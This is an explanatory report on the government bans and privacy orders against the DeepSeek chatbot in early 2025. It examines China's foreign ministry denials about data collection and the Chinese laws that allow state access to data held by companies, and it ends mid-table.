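# China's foreign ministry and the government bans on DeepSeek, February 2025

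## Which governments restricted DeepSeek, and what reasons did they give?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, and its chatbot has the same name. Between late January and mid-February 2025, public authorities in the United States, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the chatbot, mostly citing data security or privacy. Newspapers called nearly all of these restrictions bans, although they differed greatly. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing never asks firms to collect or store data illegally, and that it opposes politicizing trade and technology. How convincing that reply is depends largely on what each authority had done and why.

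### The service, the open weights and the privacy policy

DeepSeek was founded in July 2023 and belongs to High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. It became famous for two claims about its models. In December 2024 it said the computing cost of training V3 was just under $6 million, and in January it released R1, which it said was at least as good as o1, from the American firm OpenAI. Together, the two claims shook investors' belief that AI needs enormous spending, according to *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025). On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, a fall that *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) attributes to R1. By the end of the month DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States.

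The DeepSeek service consists of the app, the website and a paid interface for programmers, and it sends whatever a user types to the company's servers. DeepSeek also publishes open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run on their own machine without having to send prompts to the company. The technology site BGR noted this option, adding that V3 and R1 would not run on an iPhone or an Android phone. Most people who tried DeepSeek that January therefore used the service.

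DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy at the time that it kept their information in "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported that the data it might collect included dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords, typed and spoken prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses, phone models, and "keystroke patterns or rhythms". Much of this is ordinary for the industry, and Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), an NPR report, noted that ChatGPT and other American chatbots gather a similar volume. DeepSeek differed because it stored the data in China, where companies answer to the Chinese government.

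DeepSeek later told South Korean investigators that it had drafted the keystroke clause before deciding what data to collect, and that it had never collected any keystroke data, according to Christakis and Raj. Officials reading the policy in January could not have known of this explanation. DeepSeek (2025) issued a revised policy on 14 February, with a new section for European users setting out a legal basis for each use of their data. The servers stayed in China, and the company also reserved the right to share data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities where it believed in good faith that this was necessary for certain purposes.

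### Three kinds of "ban"

A government-device ban stops public employees from using a product on official devices or networks but leaves the public free to use it. In a privacy order, a regulator tells the company to stop handling people's data, and ordinary users may lose the service as a result. An advisory notice urges caution without forbidding use. South Korea issued something close to all three within two weeks.

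| Date (2025) | Who acted | Form | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Memo | Ban on service members, private use included |
| 28 January | Pentagon's network agency | Network block | Government-device ban |
| 30 January | Garante, Italy | Order no. 33 under EU privacy law | Privacy order |
| About 30 January | US House of Representatives | Administrative notice | Government-device ban |
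| 31 January | NASA | Memo | Government-device ban |
| 31 January | Governor of Texas | Governor's ban | Government-device ban |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Warning under 2019 rules | Between advice and ban |
| 3 February | Taiwan's premier | Cabinet announcement | Ban for public bodies |
| 4 February | Australia's Home Affairs secretary | Mandatory Direction 001-2025 | Government-device ban |
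| By 6 February | South Korean ministries | Network blocks | Government-device bans |
| 10 February | Governor of New York | Statewide ban | Government-device ban |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | Executive Order 46 | Government-device ban, extended to state wifi |
| 15 February | PIPC, South Korea | Recommendation, which DeepSeek accepted | Privacy measure, new downloads only |

### Washington and Rome, 24 to 31 January

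The US Navy was the first to act. In a memo of 24 January, three days before the market fell, it told its personnel not to download or use DeepSeek's model "in any capacity", at work or privately, citing "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". On its face, the ban covers the open weights as well as the app. On 28 January the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on the Pentagon's networks, after reports that Defense Department employees had been using it on government devices for about two days. The White House confirmed the same day that the National Security Council was reviewing the model. Inside Global Tech gives these dates and quotations.

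Italy raised questions of privacy law. On 28 January its data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It asked what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China. In its press release, *IA* (2025), the Garante cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

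The companies replied within a day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but that the website still worked and people who had registered earlier could still log in. It considered this enough to establish jurisdiction, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. In its second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

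The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) is the order itself, and its reasoning is worth following point by point, because it is the fullest legal text that any of these authorities produced in January. The Garante found that the companies:

- had failed to clarify the main points it had asked about (Article 31);
- had published a privacy policy in English only, without all the information the law requires (Articles 12 to 14);
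- had not given a precise legal basis for each use of the data (Article 6);
- had, by leaving users so poorly informed, impaired their rights over their own data (Chapter III);
- stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR demands, in particular on security (Article 32);
- had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27).

Only one of the Garante's six findings concerns China. It is about the security of processing and does not mention Chinese intelligence agencies or national security. Christakis and Raj think the Garante made a good choice in relying on security. Under European guidelines, data that a foreign company collects directly from its users does not count as a "transfer" abroad, so the GDPR's special transfer rules are a weak basis for a case against DeepSeek, while the duty of security applies whether or not there is a transfer.

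On these findings, the Garante declared the processing unlawful and imposed a "definitive limitation", effective immediately, on the handling of data about people in Italy. The word "definitive" is slightly misleading, because the authority acted urgently, opened an investigation at the same time and reserved any further decision until the investigation ended. The order binds the two companies, which face fines and a criminal penalty if they breach it, but not their users. In press coverage, Lim dates the nationwide block to 28 January, which was the day of the information request. Michigan Public reported that regulators had blocked the app from the stores, but the companies had told the Garante that they had removed it themselves.

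Elsewhere in Europe, regulators mostly asked questions. Ireland's privacy regulator requested information on 29 January, several German authorities opened a joint investigation on 14 February, and Christakis and Raj list inquiries or complaints in several other countries between those dates. Lithuania's inspectorate published a notice on 11 February advising citizens to be careful with the app.

In Washington, the Chief Administrative Officer of the House of Representatives sent congressional offices a notice around 30 January barring staff from installing DeepSeek on House-issued phones, computers or tablets, or using it for official work. This was a device ban, although Michigan Public called it a warning. The stated reason was that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software and infect devices". Unlike the other reasons given for restrictions, this one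 concerns third parties and would apply to any suddenly popular app, wherever its servers were.

NASA's Chief AI Officer followed on 31 January with a memo barring employees from putting agency data into DeepSeek or accessing it through NASA's devices and networks. According to Lim, the agency was concerned about security and privacy. On the same day, Texas became the first American state to act. Governor Greg Abbott banned AI apps with ties to China, including DeepSeek, from state devices, citing "data-harvesting AI" and espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

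### Taiwan, Australia and the South Korean ministries

Over a weekend, Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, went from advising restrictions on DeepSeek to prohibiting it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' notice is titled *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, but its text describes a "special warning" that advises agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict DeepSeek's products. Chin's *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says* dates the announcement to Friday, 31 January. The ministry reasoned that DeepSeek is a Chinese product, that using it sends data across borders, and that information may leak.

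The notice was based on principles that the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, adopted in 2019 for products that endanger national cyber security. These cover central and local agencies, public schools and state-owned enterprises and, through the supervising ministries, critical infrastructure and government-funded foundations. On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced that all government agencies would be banned from using DeepSeek. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) treated this as a toughening of the earlier language, which seems right.

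According to the Taipei Times (2025), the cabinet's spokeswoman said Cho's concerns went beyond data to possible breaches of copyright, ideological censorship and bias in the training data. She also said public universities and research institutes could still use DeepSeek with approval. Wu Cheng-wen, the minister for science, advised them to download the model to computers that held no personal data, in effect telling them to use the open weights instead of DeepSeek's service. Lee Yen-hsiu, an opposition legislator, complained that the digital ministry had explained too little and that such a broad rule could hurt research and students.

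Australia issued its ban on Tuesday 4 February. Under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rulebook, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can issue directions that government bodies must obey. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists Direction 001-2025 under that date, which requires federal bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services on government systems and devices, and to remove any they find. AFP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025) reported that the removals had to start on 5 February.

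The secretary, Stephanie Foster, wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes her explanation that DeepSeek gathered a great deal of data, and that agencies had to manage the risk of a foreign government accessing it through "extrajudicial directions" that conflicted with Australian law. Her concern was compelled access, in which a state uses its legal powers to make a company hand over data or help its agencies. No other authority described this concern as precisely in those weeks, and the Chinese ministry's denial has to address it. Foster did not name China, and Verdict reported that the government said it based the ban on risk, not on the company's Chinese origins.

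Only agencies with national security or regulatory work could ask for an exemption. This made the rule stricter than Australia's 2023 TikTok ban, which let an agency's security chief approve use for a "legitimate business reason". Andrew Charlton, the government's special envoy for cybersecurity, said on television the next morning that DeepSeek would remain available to the public on private devices.

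Some Australian states then copied the order, but with an exception for some models that agencies run themselves. The South Australian Government repeated Foster's reasoning in a ruling that took effect on 5 February, but its definition excluded any open-source language model that an agency runs on its own system, with suitable precautions and with the "entire codebase" open to inspection. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* makes the same exception. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, though it is debatable whether weights meet the codebase requirement. Still, the exception makes it fairly clear that these two governments were much more worried about data leaving their systems than about the model itself.

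South Korea's foreign and defence ministries were the first there to block DeepSeek, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2025) that drew on the Korean daily Chosun Ilbo. Seong, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that the environment ministry and the ministry for women and family had also blocked it by Thursday 6 February, while the education ministry sent universities an advisory. Ministry sources told the news agency Yonhap, according to Lim, that officials were concerned about how DeepSeek collected user data. The blocks applied to government computers, not private phones.

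A reporter who asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the restrictions also named India and Japan. *Taiwan bans DeepSeek AI in public sectors for security* (Wang, 2025) lists India among the countries that took protective measures. Christakis and Raj list Japan among the states that banned DeepSeek on government devices, and Chin writes that Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, was considering a basic law on generative AI.

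### New York and Virginia

Two more American governors restricted DeepSeek the following week. On 10 February, Kathy Hochul of New York barred the app from state-managed devices and networks, citing "serious concerns" about foreign government surveillance and censorship. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed Executive Order 46 the next day. In his office's announcement, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025), he spoke of safeguarding the state's operations and information from the Chinese Communist Party.

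Virginia's order is broader than the usual device ban. It covers contractors who use state equipment as well as state employees, and it bars anyone, including a visitor with a private phone, from downloading or using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks.

The federal government as a whole still had no ban. On 7 February Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, and Gottheimer spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. His allegation that theft was already under way went much further than Foster's claim, which was about exposure to a foreign government's orders. A week earlier, Michigan Public had found no public reports of Chinese officials using DeepSeek to access Americans' personal information.

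### South Korea's privacy regulator

The last measure of the period came from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). According to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, the PIPC sent DeepSeek questions about its data handling at the end of January and began its own analysis of the service. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a law firm, Bae, Kim & Lee, as its agent in the country, and then told the commission that it had been somewhat negligent about Korean law when it launched worldwide. The commission judged that fixing the problems would take considerable time and recommended a suspension in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. Officials announced the removal on Monday 17 February.

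Nam Seok, who directs the PIPC's investigations, told reporters that DeepSeek had collected too much data and had not given proper notice that it passed data to third parties. He also said that user information had gone to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, but did not say what information. The Korea Times' *China's AI model downloads temporarily blocked in South Korea over privacy concerns* (2025) called this a leak. Nam called it a transfer, at least in translation, and said it broke Korean privacy law.

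South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, said in a press release that DeepSeek had "acknowledged that considerations for domestic privacy laws were somewhat lacking", as quoted in AFP's *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores* (2025). Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea* (2025) reports that the company conceded it had failed to take some of the rules into account. By contrast, DeepSeek had argued in Italy less than three weeks earlier that European law did not apply to it. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement.

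The Korea Times called the pause voluntary, but DeepSeek was following a regulator's recommendation. Nam added that he knew of no other country where the company had suspended its service voluntarily, and said that in Italy the authorities had suspended it. That does not quite fit the Garante's order, which records that the companies had removed the app from Italian stores before any order was issued.

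The Korean measure was also milder than the Italian one. It stopped only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a computer. Nam said that blocking these users was not easy because of the nature of the internet. The commission instead asked them to keep personal information out of their prompts until it finished its inspection. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek accepted the commission's corrections and published a privacy policy in Korean.

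## What exactly did the foreign ministry say?

China's foreign ministry commented on DeepSeek at least four times in February 2025. On 5 February it issued a written statement on Australia's ban, and its spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered reporters' questions on 6, 10 and 17 February. Newspapers mostly quoted one or two sentences from these replies, often in their own translation. The ministry publishes transcripts of its briefings in Chinese and English, so anyone can check Guo's exact wording. The written statement is harder to check because the press quoted only parts of it.

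### The statement on Australia, 5 February

The ministry said it opposed the "politicisation of economic, trade and technological issues", according to *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on government devices*, a story by the news agency AFP published by eNCA. It also said that the Chinese government had never required companies or individuals to "illegally collect or store data", and never would. Chinese officials went on repeating both claims.

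The ministry released the statement on Wednesday night, according to *China Criticizes Australia's Ban on DeepSeek for Government Devices* (2025) by Australia's public broadcaster, ABC. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, had briefed reporters that day, but the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2025* contains no question about DeepSeek. So the ministry seems to have issued the statement separately from the briefing.

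Some of the coverage greatly overstated the denial. Both ABC and Radio Free Asia's *China calls Australia's DeepSeek ban 'politicization of technological issues'* said China had "strongly denied" that the app was being used to collect data. In the sentence they quoted, the ministry denied only that the Chinese government requires companies to collect or store data illegally. Denying that the app collected data would have been absurd, since DeepSeek's own privacy policy listed the data.

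### The answer to Yonhap, 6 February

At Guo's briefing the next day, a reporter from Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, said that some South Korean government departments had blocked DeepSeek, that there had been earlier news of bans or restrictions in Italy, Australia, India, the United States and Japan, and that some companies had blocked it too. The reporter asked how China saw such moves. The official English text of the briefing is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025* (2025).

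Guo said he had noted this. He then gave four sentences that named neither DeepSeek nor any government.

Guo began by saying that the Chinese government "attaches great importance" to data privacy and security and protects data "in accordance with the law". He did not say which law he meant, or how it applied to a foreign user's prompts on a server in China.

Guo then said, "We have never asked and will never ask any company or individual to collect ..." *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2025年2月6日)* (2025), a copy of the ministry's transcript on a Chinese-language news site, includes both the Chinese and the English. The Chinese phrase is 以违法形式采集或存储数据, which means roughly "to collect or store data in an unlawful form". On the same day, *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025), in the state-run Beijing newspaper Global Times, translated the end of the sentence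 as "in an illegal manner", which is closer to the Chinese than "against laws". None of the versions specifies whose laws apply.

In the English version the speaker is "we", which could mean the foreign ministry alone. In Chinese, the data-protection statement and the denial form one sentence whose subject is 中国政府, the Chinese government, so Guo was speaking for the government as a whole. The verb is 要求, which can mean anything from "ask" to "demand". The ministry's translators chose "ask", while AFP and Global Times used "require" or "demand". The choice matters in English because denying that the government ever asked covers informal requests as well as orders. It is unclear from the Chinese word how much Guo meant to deny.

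Guo was probably repeating the previous day's statement, of 5 February, more or less word for word. AFP's quotation from that statement has a gap just after "The Chinese government", exactly where the clause on data protection appears in Guo's single Chinese sentence.

Guo then said that China "has all along opposed moves to overstretch the concept of national security" or to "politicize trade and tech issues". The Chinese verb for "overstretch", 泛化, means to generalize or apply too broadly, and the phrase that the ministry translates as "trade and tech" also covers economic issues, as in AFP's version of the earlier statement. Guo stated a general principle and did not say that any particular restriction on DeepSeek was political, but given the question he was answering, that was clearly what he meant.

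He ended with a pledge: "We will firmly protect the lawful rights and interests of Chinese companies." He did not say how.

The reporter's list combined very different measures. It included Italy's order under privacy law, Australia's ban on using DeepSeek on government devices, and private companies, which do not set national security policy and so cannot overstretch it. Guo did not distinguish among them. Answering the privacy and security complaints separately would have been more informative, but the reporter did not ask for that, and spokespeople at these briefings seldom say more than they have to.

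### Taiwan gets its answer elsewhere

Taiwan had banned DeepSeek from its public bodies three days before this briefing, but neither the Yonhap reporter nor Guo mentioned it. Beijing does not treat Taiwan as a matter of foreign policy. When AFP asked about Chinese balloons near the island, Lin Jian replied, "This is not a question about foreign affairs," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*.

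The reply on Taiwan came on 12 February from a different body, the State Council's Taiwan Affairs Office. Its spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, was far blunter than Guo. According to Global Times' *DPP banning DeepSeek only harms Taiwan's interests* (2025), she said the authorities of Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party feared and resented the mainland's high-tech products. She accused them of imposing bans arbitrarily "under the pretext of security concerns" and using "anti-intellectualism" to stir up feeling against China. She also said that DeepSeek had topped the download charts in more than 100 countries and regions, and that people in Taiwan were welcome to use the mainland's AI models.

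*Beijing says Taiwan's ban on DeepSeek anti-intellectual, absurd* (2025), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives much the same account. Zhu does not repeat the denial about data in either report. She attacked the motives of those who imposed the ban and named their party, which Guo had not done with any foreign government.

### Open source and the answer of 10 February

Guo next spoke about DeepSeek in response to a friendlier question, which did not mention the bans. A reporter from China Daily, another state-run newspaper, described the company's model as open-source, free for commercial use and cheaper to train than similar products, and asked for a comment.

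In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, Guo first referred technical matters to the "competent authorities". He then said that China took the safety and security of AI seriously and supported innovation by its companies. He added that China had helped developing countries build capacity, and that it argued AI technologies "should be open-sourced" so that all countries could benefit. He addressed the restrictions only indirectly, at the end, by saying that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", overstretching national security and politicizing trade and technology. The remark about ideology was new since 6 February. He did not repeat the earlier denial, but nobody had asked about data.

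The praise of open source is partly fair, since DeepSeek does publish open weights. But most of the restrictions mainly targeted the DeepSeek service, and Guo did not distinguish the service from the weights.

At the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked about a Wall Street Journal story that Beijing was drawing up a list of American technology firms to target with antitrust investigations. Guo said he was not familiar with it, and added that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and tech issues". He had used almost the same sentence about DeepSeek, although this question concerned pressure that China itself was reportedly planning against foreign companies. It is evidently a stock phrase, so its use in the DeepSeek replies is weak evidence that the ministry had looked closely at any of the restrictions.

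### South Korea's suspension, 17 February

On 17 February, the day South Korean officials announced the suspension of downloads, AFP asked the ministry to comment. Guo's answer, in the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 17, 2025*, was shorter and milder than the one on 6 February.

Guo again referred specific questions to the competent authorities. He said the government "as always, asks our companies to strictly abide by local laws and regulations" when they do business abroad. He also said China hoped that "relevant countries" would refrain from broadening the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology, whereas eleven days earlier it had "opposed" such conduct. Guo did not repeat the earlier denial or pledge to protect Chinese companies.

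The line about local laws fit the circumstances, since DeepSeek had already conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. Guo did not contest that concession or criticize the regulator. But Global Times' *Chinese FM responds to S.Korea's claim* (2025) reported that Guo returned to the assurance that China protects data by law on 24 April, in response to a further Korean finding about DeepSeek.

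### The older denial, written for TikTok

The ministry had made this denial before the DeepSeek bans. On 24 March 2023, the day after TikTok's chief executive testified before the US Congress, Reuters asked the ministry about Chinese influence over the app and whether its parent company, ByteDance, received Americans' data. According to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on March 24, 2023*, the spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the government had never asked, and would never ask, any company or person to "collect or provide data, information or intelligence located abroad" in breach of "local laws".

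The ministry had used a nearly identical denial weeks before the DeepSeek bans. Global Times reported that Guo gave it on 17 January 2025, when a reporter asked about Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that had filed complaints against six Chinese companies. On 20 January, the Financial Times asked about Elon Musk's remark that it was right to question an app that could harvest American data. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on January 20, 2025*, Mao first said that internet companies need to observe local laws, and then gave the denial. On 17 February, Guo repeated the line about local laws without the denial.

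| Date | Subject of the question | What China says it never asks for or requires | Whose law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | TikTok | To collect or provide "data, information or intelligence located abroad" | "local laws" |
| 17 January 2025 | Noyb's complaints | To collect or provide "data and intelligence located overseas" | "local laws" |
| 20 January 2025 | TikTok | To collect or provide "data located abroad" | "local laws" |
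| 5 February 2025 | DeepSeek, Australia's ban | To "illegally collect or store data" | Not stated |
| 6 February 2025 | DeepSeek, South Korea and others | To "collect or store data" | "laws" |
| 11 July 2025 | TikTok and the EU | To "collect or store data" | "the law" |

Between 20 January and 5 February, the ministry replaced "provide" with "store" and dropped both the location of the data and the word "local". In the older wording, China denied asking companies to hand over data held in another country in violation of that country's law. The DeepSeek wording does not mention handing over data or specify whether "laws" means Chinese law, the law of the user's country, or both.

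None of these transcripts explains the change, and it may not mean much. The older wording also varied. It included "intelligence" on 17 January but not on 20 January, although the 17 January version is a newspaper's translation. In July 2025 Mao also used the newer wording, "collect or store", in a reply about TikTok, according to *China guarantees legal data privacy protection* (2025) from CCTV+, the video service of China's state broadcaster. Still, the sentence Guo gave in February clearly covers different acts from the one he gave three weeks earlier.

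### The ambassador and the Global Times

The fullest Chinese defence of DeepSeek came from Xiao Qian, the ambassador in Canberra, in an article for The Australian on 3 March. Global Times' *For Australia, China is ready to be a partner* (2025) gives the article's title as "China a willing AI partner in building bright new world". Xiao repeated both of the ministry's claims more directly than Guo had, as the extracts in Chambers (2025), *Beijing envoy's AI 'overstretch'*, show. He wrote that restricting DeepSeek "under the pretext of 'security risks'" was an attempt to overstretch national security and politicize trade, and warned that such policies "will only lead to self-isolation".

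Xiao also vouched for the company, which Guo had avoided doing. He wrote that DeepSeek's privacy policies "comply with the most stringent international standards" and that it used encryption and anonymization to prevent misuse of data. Global Times' *Chinese ambassador calls for China, Australia AI cooperation* (2025) adds that Xiao contrasted DeepSeek with AI companies that hide how they process data behind "commercial confidentiality".

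The claim about privacy policies was hard to defend by March. Italy's regulator had found in January that the policy lacked information that European law requires, and DeepSeek had admitted shortcomings in South Korea two weeks before the article appeared. Xiao may have meant the policy that the company revised on 14 February, but the Korean corrections were still two months away. He was right that DeepSeek disclosed where it stored data, but Australia's concern was the location itself.

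On the day of the ministry's first statement, the Global Times published *Australia's ban on DeepSeek reflects ideological bias* (2025), which quoted Chinese academics who called the ban ideological. It also quoted Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations. Fu listed Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek, asked how many more bans the United States wanted, and said, "We don't need more bans."

### No countermeasures

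The ministry talked about protecting Chinese companies, but it announced no countermeasure over DeepSeek in Guo's three answers or in the published parts of the 5 February statement. It also did not report any diplomatic protest or call on any government by name to lift a restriction.

The ministry used much stronger language on other subjects during the same two weeks. On 5 February, after the US Postal Service stopped taking parcels from China and Hong Kong, Lin Jian said that China would "continue to take necessary measures" to defend its companies. Beijing had already answered American tariffs with its own. On 17 February, a few minutes after the question about DeepSeek, Guo said China had "lodged serious protests" over a joint statement by South Korea, the United States and Japan that touched on Taiwan. When the ministry next responded to an American ban on DeepSeek, in March, Mao Ning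 again opposed politicization and promised to safeguard Chinese companies (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

Guo did not ask the governments for evidence either. Mao came close to doing so over TikTok in 2023, when she said Washington had offered no proof of a threat and was acting on a "presumption of guilt".

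## Does the denial answer the worry about Chinese state access to data?

The denial mostly does not answer the worry. Guo Jiakun denied that Beijing asks companies to collect or store data illegally. Stephanie Foster, who issued Australia's ban, was worried that a foreign government could order DeepSeek to hand over data the company already held, and such an order can be legal in China.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises the US Congress, Cory (2026) argued that a Chinese firm "does not need to be tasked with data collection" for Chinese agencies to be able to reach its data. The firm only needs to hold data that the agencies can lawfully demand. The risk would therefore exist even if DeepSeek's managers were acting in good faith and no official had ever asked them for anything. Cory also cited a 2020 advisory from the US Department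 of Homeland Security, which warned that Chinese data-centre firms might have to share data secretly, even where the request broke the law of the country they were operating in.

Where data is held may matter as much as the company's nationality. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws gave Beijing broader legal grounds to access data that American firms hold in China.

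### What Chinese law lets agencies demand

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gets a lot of attention in Washington, mainly because of Article 7. In Tanner's translation (*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017), the article obliges every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" in line with the law. They must also protect any intelligence secrets they know of, so a company that helps an agency probably cannot tell the user. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand the support, assistance and cooperation they need when they are "legally carrying forth intelligence work".

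Article 8 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organizations. Later articles forbid officers to exceed their powers or leak personal information, and let anyone report abuses. But under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can face prosecution or up to fifteen days' detention.

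A May 2017 draft of the law listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text lists only "organizations" and citizens. Tanner sees this as a softening, though he doubts that it gives companies much relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, thinks the lawmakers chose the general word to cover every kind of organization. On either reading, DeepSeek would find it hard to argue that it is not an organization.

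The Data Security Law of 2021 is more directly relevant to a chatbot. Article 35 lets police and state security bodies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations. In the Cyber Policy Portal's translation, they must first complete "strict approval formalities", and the organizations and individuals concerned "shall cooperate". The article does not require a court's approval and makes no exception for data about foreigners.

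In China Daily's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to an overseas judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. According to Cory, it applies to all data, however trivial, and a company that breaks it faces fines of up to 5 million yuan. The article does not itself give Chinese agencies access to data, but an Italian prosecutor investigating what happened to a user's prompts would need Beijing's permission to get DeepSeek's records from China.

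China also has a privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to state bodies. They may not go beyond what their statutory duties require, according to China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Article 35 obliges them to notify the people whose information they process unless notification would hinder their duties, as it nearly always would in intelligence work. They also do not always need consent. China Justice Observer translates Article 13 as allowing anyone to process personal information where this is "necessary for the performance of statutory duties or obligations", which plausibly covers both an agency requesting data and a company handing it over.

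The journal article *China's emerging data protection framework* concludes that the privacy law mainly governs relations between large technology companies and consumers. It finds that the law clearly resembles privacy laws elsewhere but contains no "meaningful constraints on data collection and use by the state".

### How much protection "in accordance with law" gives

The ministry defended these laws in 2019, when a reporter asked Geng Shuang, then a spokesperson, about American accusations against Huawei. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019* (2019), he said critics were quoting Article 7 out of context. He said the intelligence services also had to obey the law and protect people's rights, and that the data and privacy protections in other Chinese laws applied to intelligence work too. He added that the United States,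 Britain, Australia and other Western countries had similar laws.

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate offers some independent support for a narrow reading of Article 7. Cory reports that Daum thinks it far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather information. This would matter a great deal to an engineer whom an agency asked to spy on a customer, but it matters less to a company that already has the file an agency wants, because Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers that situation independently of Article 7.

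Critics ask who would enforce the limits. Tanner finds in the intelligence law no explicit right to refuse a demand, no definition of "intelligence" or of obstruction, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. A company could complain, but perhaps only to the agency itself. In the United States, by contrast, companies have gone to court over intelligence requests. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) quotes a Chinese provision that treats refusing legally required help with counter-espionage as intent to obstruct it.

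The Financial Times, in an article about Huawei, found no public example of a company resisting such a request, other than by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm told the newspaper that "China does not have such a litigation path". A spokesperson for another firm, Zhong Lun, replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of published precedents is normal. Companies have complied. The journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005 after Yahoo, an American company, provided information about his emails.

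The critics have the better argument about enforcement. Article 8 contains real limits, but companies have no independent court where they can invoke them. Geng was right that Western governments also compel companies to hand over data, but courts there can review the demands, and Cory notes that large American cloud firms publish figures on them.

Some accounts overstate what Chinese law requires. McNamee, in *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*, writes that companies in China must give the government any data on request, but Article 35 requires a security or law-enforcement purpose and prior approval. Carlsson argues that the duty to help predates the 2017 law, and that custom and the distribution of power make it hard for companies to resist. If she is right, the wording of Article 7 matters less than either side suggests.

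### An official's draft

Suppose an Australian trade official, ignoring the ban, pastes a draft negotiating position into the DeepSeek app and asks for a shorter version. The app sends the text to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the company keeps it, as it discloses in its privacy policy. Months later, a state security agency decides that the draft bears on China's national security. It completes the approvals under Article 35 and asks DeepSeek for the official's chat history. DeepSeek hands it over. Neither tells the official, because telling them would hinder the agency's work.

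This is the compelled access that Foster described, yet nothing Guo said on 6 February would be false. The agency did not ask DeepSeek to collect or store the draft, since the company had already done both for its own business, and the request was legal in China. Guo's assurance that the government protects data "in accordance with the law" would also hold, because the law allows the request.

The older denial about TikTok doesn't cover the draft, which is in China. The ministry also denied asking companies to "provide" data, but Mao Ning limited the denial to data "located abroad". Geng's version in 2019 had the same limit. He also objected to foreign governments using their own laws to force companies to provide data stored in China, so he evidently regarded data on Chinese soil as a matter for Chinese law.

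Small changes to the story give different answers:

| What the agency asks DeepSeek to do | Does it contradict the denial of 6 February 2025? | Does it contradict the TikTok denial of March 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the draft from a server in China, as Chinese law allows | No | No, because the data is not abroad |
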